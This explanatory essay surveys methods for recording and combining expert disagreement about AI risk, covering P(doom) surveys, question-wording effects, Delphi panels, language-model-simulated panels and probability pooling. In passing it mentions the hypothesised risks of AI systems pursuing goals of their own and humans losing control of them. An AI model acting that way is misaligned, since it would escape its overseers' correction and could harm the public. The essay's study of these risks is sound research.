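# Methods for Recording and Resolving Expert Disagreement about AI Risk

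## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders hold very different views on whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People often state their view as a single probability, informally called "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives a range from 99%, the estimate of computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Scientific assessments, expert panels, courts and forecasting projects have developed methods for recording such disagreement accurately or reducing it.

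In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its paper, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, reports that the worried group, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions), gave 0.12%. The worried group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics', even though both groups had studied the same material.

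### What a probability of catastrophe means

Nobody can run the twenty-first century a thousand times and count the disasters. A figure such as 20% is therefore a degree of belief: it measures how strongly a person expects something to happen. Prices make the idea concrete. Someone at 20% would think 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs, and someone at 0.12% would pay about a tenth of a cent. (A ticket on human extinction would of course be hard to cash.)

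Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges with reasons. The organisers define the event and the date, choose the experts, ask the questions, and combine the answers or set them side by side. The best-known example in this field is the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. For each milestone, each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

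Critics object that AI researchers have no valid technical basis for such numbers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, agrees in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the forecasts are rough, but replies that policy already relies on guesses about the future, which usually go unacknowledged.

How far to trust the numbers depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should occur. Checking calibration requires many questions with known answers. There are none for existential catastrophe, so outcomes cannot directly show whether 20% or 0.12% was the better estimate. The available evidence on related questions is not reassuring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an older finding, from a small dataset, that forecasters tended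 to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked.

### Five things a gap can contain

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some support for this, since the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, the same as the whole sample. Unfamiliarity also can't explain much of the gap between two groups who had read the same documents, but at least five other factors can.

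Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can include extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Someone who counts only extinction will report a lower probability than someone who counts all three, even if they expect the same future. Definitions of HLMI (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) also vary. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) defined it as a machine able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and Grace and colleagues required every task. Estimates of risk also depend on the time limit. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next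 1,000 years, so part of their scepticism is about when it would happen.

Experts also disagree about observable facts, including present ones such as how much AI already speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that the evaluation group METR estimates the developer Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Two forecasters with identical theories would predict different dates if one started from 1.3 and the other from 3.

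Experts also disagree about causal models, meaning beliefs about what leads to what. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI systems, as a natural consequence of automating AI research. They differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would go, and academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at AI companies did. Better measurement of today's coding tools would only partly narrow this disagreement, because it is about what happens once the tools can work without people.

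A fourth difference, over how to weigh thin evidence, is harder to see. Suppose two people find every step of an argument for catastrophe plausible. One thinks a plausible argument should change their estimate a lot, while the other thinks it should change it less, having seen many plausible arguments fail. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 0.12% is odds of roughly 1 to 830. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the probability of seeing that evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if not. This ratio would have to be about 200 to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%. Someone who distrusts chains of reasoning will rarely assign such a high ratio to an untested one.

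*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on thin evidence. It compares people who warn about AI risk to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to support them. On this view, risk management normally relies on contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement wherever doing nothing is itself a choice. The paper also addresses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, they might forbid almost anything. Its answer relies on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which helps less when equally informed people disagree.

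Finally, people differ over values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on AI and work. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will adjust without new policy, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action to help the people it harms, which can't be settled by employment statistics alone.

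### Which kind divides the public debate

The Altman–Dalio comparison comes from *Why They Disagree*, in which researchers at INSEAD and two other business schools tried to find out which of these differences matter most. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The first version of the paper classified the guests' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A September 2026 revision, which covers episodes 1 to 493, adds a fifth type by separating forecasts from present facts. None of the five types covers how people weigh thin evidence, so a difference of that kind would probably appear as a forecast.

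The method uses language models to extract what each guest said about AI's risks and effects and break it into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. The models then pair every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For existential risk, that gives 9,182 pairs, and the models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of them. In those pairs, they look for premises that contradict each other, label each contradiction by type, and count it as a root unless settling another contradiction would make it disappear.

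Guests on a technical podcast talk a lot about facts, so raw counts would be misleading. Koçak and colleagues instead compare each type's share of the root clashes with its share of the premises.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root clashes | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
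| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On existential risk, the sides disagreed about causal premises well over three times as often as about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that people's own AI assistants will block attacks by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies in effect that permanent control of a self-modifying system would need software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that extinction allows no second try. At root, they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures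 applies to a harm that nobody can recover from.

In debates about AI companions, by contrast, values made up 33.4% of the clashes but 25.6% of the premises. Definitions were also over-represented among the clashes, because guests disagreed about what counts as real human connection. The sample was small, and neither excess is statistically significant.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the main result also depends on a later step, in which the models sorted clashes by type. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer many of the premises that would reveal a conflict of values. One host also chose the guests. Koçak and colleagues respond that the Forecasting Research Institute's project, in which opponents were in direct contact for months, also traced the dispute to causal models and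 forecasts. This agreement between two very different methods is the best reason to believe the result, at least as it applies to people who work on AI or argue about it in public.

### How wording can create a gap

Some apparent disagreement comes from how a question is worded and reflects no actual dispute. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one randomly chosen set of respondents when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another set when machines could do so for every *occupation*. They told both sets to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The averaged forecast for full automation reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

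The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They point out that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The two questions therefore differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Still, a newspaper could report "experts expect full automation by 2047" or "not before 2116" from the same survey. A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merges the two sets of answers and recommends quoting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

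The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. For the tasks version, respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put the date with a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away.

Questions about extinction show a smaller but odder effect. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A separate group gave a median of 10% that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be a more likely cause than AI advances as a whole.

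A study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. When they gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of AI extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the expert survey, because the effect has appeared only once and because a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't settle which form of question gets closer to what people believe.

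Comparisons with later surveys need the same care. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) adapted the extinction question for an audience and found a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the new wording added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

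AI Impacts has since run a 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a panel questioned in April and May 2026, likewise reports that within nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Only about 35% preferred slower progress in 2023, but Grace and colleagues had asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and that difference in the question could explain some of the apparent shift.

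### Two tests for a method

A method for handling such disputes can make them more tractable, meaning that the parties can name an observation or argument that would change at least one side's view. Separately, it can leave an auditable record that shows an outsider who made each judgment behind a conclusion, what evidence they used, and what changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a small example of a disagreement that evidence could help resolve. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years of AI advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, which can be tested. Sometimes such evidence arrives. After METR's estimate of the current speed-up, Lifland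 and colleagues all came to expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of it before 2029. They already leaned that way, so their shift is weak evidence of how sceptics would respond.

Grace and colleagues made their results auditable by publishing their questions, sample sizes and distributions, which let others reanalyse the automation dates. But an outsider who wants to know why a particular researcher said 10% will find mostly numbers. The podcast arguments contain many reasons but almost no probabilities.

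Recording a disagreement and resolving it are different aims, and pursuing only one of them causes problems. A committee that had to issue a single figure for the 2023 dispute might compromise on about 10%, a number that neither group held. A minister who read that figure would not learn that one informed group considered the danger remote while another considered it one of the largest facing humanity, or what evidence would change their minds. A bare list of estimates from zero to 99% would show the disagreement, but it would give the minister no way to choose between them and researchers nothing to investigate. Researchers can investigate the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, because the pace at which AI capability arrives will become visible. For the part of the Altman–Dalio dispute about what society owes to people who lose their jobs, an accurate record may be the most that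 any method can provide, with the rest left to negotiation.

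## What does the Delphi method do to disagreement?

Organisations that need one answer from divided experts usually call a meeting. Senior or talkative people often have more influence there than well-informed ones, and members defend views in front of colleagues that they might have dropped in private. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated rounds of anonymous judgements, in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Khodyakov (2023) describes its goal as exploring whether a consensus exists. Its inventors wanted more. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) set out to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. These aims can conflict, because a panel exploring whether a consensus exists can succeed by finding none.

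### A panel, round by round

Suppose a government wants to know the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths by 2035. The organisers first choose the panel by setting an entry rule, such as two years of relevant work, and deciding which fields and schools of thought to include. Later steps cannot make up for a badly chosen panel, because like-minded people will agree in the first round whether or not they are right.

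Each expert answers alone, with a number and a written reason. The organisers remove the names and send the experts a summary. It usually contains the median (the middle answer), the interquartile range (which covers the middle half of the answers) and the main reasons on each side. Everyone then answers again and may keep or change their number.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the panel fills in four questionnaires, and the organisers invite anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer. If the middle half of the estimates fall between 1% and 15%, an expert at 40% is asked to explain why, and colleagues can weigh the explanation in the next round, while an expert at 8% doesn't have to explain anything. This usefully brings out the minority's arguments, but it also makes agreeing with the majority less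 work.

The organisers also need a stopping rule. Some fix the number of rounds in advance. Others stop once the answers meet a threshold for consensus, or once people stop changing them. For a real dispute, waiting until the answers settle is the most informative rule. If they settle while still far apart, the study has found a disagreement that persists after the panel has exchanged its reasons. If the organisers instead continue until everyone agrees, the study ends only when the panel agrees or too many members drop out.

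### Seven experts and an atomic attack

Before Delphi, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had tried combining the tips of horse-racing handicappers, which they could check against the results within a day. They could not check answers to the first Delphi question this way. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to knock out the United States, and in particular its arms production. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 by the end.

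The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody knows whether the final range was accurate, because the attack never happened. Similarly, if the two sides of the 2023 dispute, at 20% and 0.12%, had gone through five rounds and ended between 2% and 5%, a reader would know that they had influenced one another, but not whether they had moved closer to the truth.

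### Accuracy or conformity?

Delphi panels converge easily, but convergence doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most cases a wide spread in the first round shrank in every later one. Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 200, so the median is 40. If everyone moves halfway towards the median, the new answers are 25, 30, 40, 60 and 120. The range has halved and the median is still 40. If the true value is 70, the panel's answer is still off by 30, but the narrower range makes it look more certain.

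The median becomes more accurate only if people revise their estimates by different amounts and in the right direction. Suppose three experts give estimates of 20, 40 and 80, and the one at 80 has good evidence. If that expert keeps the same estimate while the other two read the evidence and move to 50 and 60, the median rises from 40 to 60. Delphi therefore improves accuracy when less informed experts change their estimates for good reasons, but not when everyone simply moves towards the middle.

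Researchers can test whether the Delphi method makes estimates more accurate by using questions with known answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gave students questions from almanacs. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback more often improved them. These results may not apply to specialists judging an unprecedented technology, which is a very different task from guessing almanac facts.

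In *Delphi Assessment*, also published at RAND, Sackman (1974) measured the method against professional standards for tests and experiments and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Organisers had no repeatable way of deciding who was an expert, and experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. Sackman suspected that the organisers' feedback was producing artificial agreement through group suggestion. He wanted to replace Delphi with properly designed questionnaires, keeping it at most as an informal way of generating ideas. He expanded the critique into a book in 1975.

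Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, compared Delphi with "statistical groups", which pool individual answers without any exchange between members. Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and the same in two. Conformity alone would have left the median roughly where it started, so this result suggests that participants learned something from the feedback. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and their counts don't show how large the gains were. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

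Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment Change During Delphi-like Procedures* (2005) found both learning and conformity in the same groups. Participants made probability forecasts and then revised them. Accuracy rose when they saw either a statistical summary or other members' written reasons, but not when they merely answered again. Those with better first forecasts changed them least, which moves the median towards the truth. But when the majority was wrong, it still pulled the minority strongly towards its view, and written reasons did not prevent this.

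That finding should worry anyone planning a Delphi panel on AI risk. A panel of fifteen sceptics and five worried experts would probably drift in the opposite direction from one with five sceptics and fifteen worried experts, so the result could depend on who was invited.

### Versions that keep the camps apart

Even in some early panels, the answers to a few questions gathered around two values instead of converging, suggesting that the panel contained two schools of thought. Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi in 1970 to look for such splits. It is meant to produce the strongest opposing views on a policy question and the evidence for each, so that a decision-maker can choose between them. The organisers deliberately recruit people who disagree.

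Panel members rate each proposal's desirability and feasibility separately. They also rate each argument's importance and their confidence that it is valid. Turoff's scales have no neutral midpoint, so nobody can avoid taking a side. Members with opposing ratings explain their reasons in the next questionnaire, and the panel then evaluates those reasons. For example, two experts might both oppose a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, one because she thinks it would be good but unenforceable, the other because he thinks it would be enforceable but harmful. A single vote for or against would not show that they disagree about both desirability and feasibility. New evidence about verification could change the first expert's mind but not the second's.

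Petri Tapio's "disaggregative" Policy Delphi, from 2003, does something similar with numbers. Tapio asked Finnish transport experts what they thought would probably happen to economic output, traffic and carbon emissions, and what they would prefer to happen. He then used cluster analysis to group similar sets of answers, and each cluster became a scenario. This method preserves combinations of views that averaging would lose. For example, two experts may both expect low emissions, but one expects high growth and the other low growth.

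If 12 of 22 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 10 put it at 20%, the median is 0.1%. If two of the 12 switch to 20%, the median becomes 20%, although the dispute has hardly changed. A report that described two camps of 12 and 10 would need little revision. But clustering can also mislead, because the analyst chooses the number of clusters and the measure of similarity, and can create camps out of a continuous spread.

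### Estimating without having to agree

The IDEA protocol (short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a modified Delphi that lets experts talk to each other but doesn't require them to agree. Each person first makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the results, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Afterwards, each person makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine those second estimates.

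Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI systems add to the harm from cyberattacks. They break a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack, so experts don't have to estimate the whole risk at once. An expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to an AI model that can reliably solve a given programming task but nothing harder. Each such question comes in about five versions, with increasingly hard tasks.

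For every version, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. An expert might give limits of 20% and 50%, a best guess of 30%, and a confidence level of 80%. Asking for the limits separately helps reduce overconfidence. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters to probe the experts' reasons during the discussion.

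The final result preserves the experts' disagreement because the computer simulation draws one expert at a time and uses all of that expert's numbers for a run. If one expert expects many clumsy attackers and another expects a few skilled ones, the simulation never combines their estimates into a compromise that neither believes in. Breaking the risk into steps also shows which disagreements matter. Two experts may differ greatly about a step that hardly affects the total damage, so they can stop arguing about it.

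Murray and colleagues also ran a small check on deference. They secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, then sent all twelve, with reasons, to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. A result from one reviewer in one field proves little, but the test takes little effort, and more elicitation projects could use it to check whether experts simply accept the numbers they are shown.

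The approach suits cyberattacks because past incidents provide starting figures for many steps. Murray and colleagues hope to extend it to loss of control over AI, though they acknowledge that this risk has no comparable baseline of harm without AI. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues published in June 2026. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. Of these, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions.

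The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert could put 60 points on "substantial", for example, and still record a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective mitigations.

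In the second and third rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings and the anonymous comments explaining them, along with summaries. AI wrote at least some of the summaries.

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimate was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

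| Risk | Catastrophic outcome by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. A large panel split between 1% and 40% could have quite a narrow interval. The order of the five also means little, since their average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

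These figures are also not comparable with estimates of existential catastrophe, because "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

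They describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They treat 10% as a convenient reference level and note that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. *MIT's Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for the public, says more flatly that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. Saeri and colleagues found participants through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend three months answering questions about its dangers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and people who choose to specialise in a risk may take it more seriously than others do. More rounds can't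 correct either bias, because the people who declined don't take part in them.

### What the panel agreed on

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to two other sets of five-point ratings, one of how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and one of how responsible they are for addressing it. According to the main text, a rating counted as consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. A supplementary note gives the second threshold as more than 50%, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. If 55% of experts answer 4, 20% answer 3, 20% answer 5 and the rest answer lower, the rating counts as consensus under the supplementary note's rule but not under the main text's.

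By the study's count, experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this contrast may come from the scale. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the requirement for answers exactly on the median is already met or nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. However, the requirement that 90% of answers lie within a point of the median is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only 4 and 5 count, while 2, 3 and 4 all count when the median is 3.

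Overall, the panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call the remaining disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence about who is exposed to a risk could in principle settle it. They call the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. More data won't settle, for example, whether a cloud-computing company should answer for harm that its customers' AI agents cause together, because that depends on how much blame one assigns to distant causes.

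The distinction is useful, but the experts' comments show that the boundary is not always clear. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating of all three. An expert might give a regulator a low score because it shouldn't act or because it can't, and only the first is a disagreement about values. One participant rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud because judges aren't responsible for crimes. Another gave them "extreme responsibility" for managing AI's problems because they have to protect the public, yet the two participants may want the same laws. On vulnerability, one participant objected that users suffer the harm from attacks on AI systems but aren't exposed to the attacks, which is an argument about what "vulnerable" means.

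Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity because each expert had given a probability distribution instead of a single rating. The typical expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed about how much probability to put on catastrophe. Experts can start from past losses when they estimate harm from cybercrime. Misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and extreme concentrations of power have no such record, so each expert has to rely on a theory of how events would unfold.

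The comments on misaligned AI show two such theories. One expert extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI can complete, expected systems by 2030 to handle jobs that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought a catastrophe quite likely without new safeguards. Another expected a growing population of narrow systems that cause many smaller harms, and so put less weight on the extremes. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on tests of their dispute, as a next step. The task lengths cited by the first expert could be used in such a test, because both experts can track them.

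Neither the paper nor its supplement gives figures for how much responses changed across the three rounds, which is a strange omission for a Delphi study. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the consensus on responsibility already existed in September or emerged from the feedback. The project has made its data public, so someone else may be able to work it out.

The supplement quotes both participants who changed their ratings and participants who kept them. One participant raised the vulnerability of schools to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' comments. Another maintained that every group was at least highly vulnerable to false information, while recognising that this might not be the consensus. But the researchers chose quotations that were representative, distinct, concrete and clear, so the quotations can't show how common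 either response was. In later rounds, the survey software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved participants a lot of work but made keeping an old answer easier than reconsidering it.

### Can language models stand in for the panel?

A Delphi study can take so long that the AI systems a panel was asked about may be out of date by the time it finishes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years. Murray and colleagues report that a single cyber risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

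Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. Each simulated panellist receives a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and produces an estimate with reasons. A mediator model summarises the answers without attribution, and the panellists then revise their estimates.

Estimates of these risks can't be checked against known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the others. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. Because each prediction used only one round, the results show that the models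 can estimate benchmark scores, but not whether the Delphi feedback improves the estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study by Murray and others, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help someone create malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of these panels. Simulated and human panels agreed less on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and on distant dates. The simulated panels estimated that melting ice sheets would raise sea level by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under high warming, while the human experts estimated 120.

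Simulated panels are least convincing as a record of disagreement. In a comparison based on a ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. The same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and feedback removes most of the variation between them. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the gap between models. The human experts in the ransomware study also moved towards their group's average, although few mentioned it in their reasons.

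The most useful result came from an ambiguous question in the ransomware questionnaire. It listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked how AI would change the ransom. Most of the simulated panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the human experts had started from the full $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. A human panel would have been much harder to reconvene. Organisers could test a draft questionnaire on simulated panellists before any expert sees it, and might catch a question that combines obligation, capability and causal influence in a single rating.

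## Should conflicting estimates be combined into one?

People who commission expert panels often want a single number, even if the panel is still divided. In the 2023 dispute over existential catastrophe, the worried group's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. With equal weights, the plain average is about 10.1%. Another common formula converts the estimates to odds, 1 to 4 and roughly 1 to 830, and takes their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. That gives odds of about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The first result is about six times the second, and neither represents the view of either group.

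### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The plain average is a linear pool. Each expert's probability p gets a weight w, the weights add up to one, and the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The second formula is a logarithmic pool. For a yes-or-no event, it raises each expert's odds o to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

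The highest estimates dominate a linear pool. If the sceptics cut their figure tenfold, to 0.012%, the linear pool falls only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 1.7% to 0.5%. A sceptic's answer of one in a thousand therefore has almost the same effect on a linear pool as an answer of one in a million. But if a single expert rules out catastrophe by answering exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others answer, so the panel would need to exclude or adjust that answer.

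The logarithmic pool is also externally Bayesian, meaning that it gives the same result whether the experts' estimates are updated on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both groups learn of a test result that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The logarithmic pool gives 6.5% whether each group multiplies its odds by four before pooling or an analyst multiplies the pooled odds by four afterward. The linear pool gives 25.2% if the groups update first and 30.9% if the analyst pools first.

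A linear pool is easier to interpret, though. Someone who thinks the groups are equally likely to have the right model, and who would accept each group's figure if its model were right, should put the risk at 10.1%.

Combining estimates can also mislead when experts give ranges. Suppose one expert is confident that a quantity lies between 10 and 20, and another that it lies between 80 and 90. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 45 to 55, where neither expects the quantity to be. A linear pool, which averages their full probability distributions, has two peaks, one for each opinion. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite a check of endpoint averaging on 33 expert panels. In 18 of them, the averaged ranges failed a standard test of statistical accuracy, usually a sign of overconfidence.

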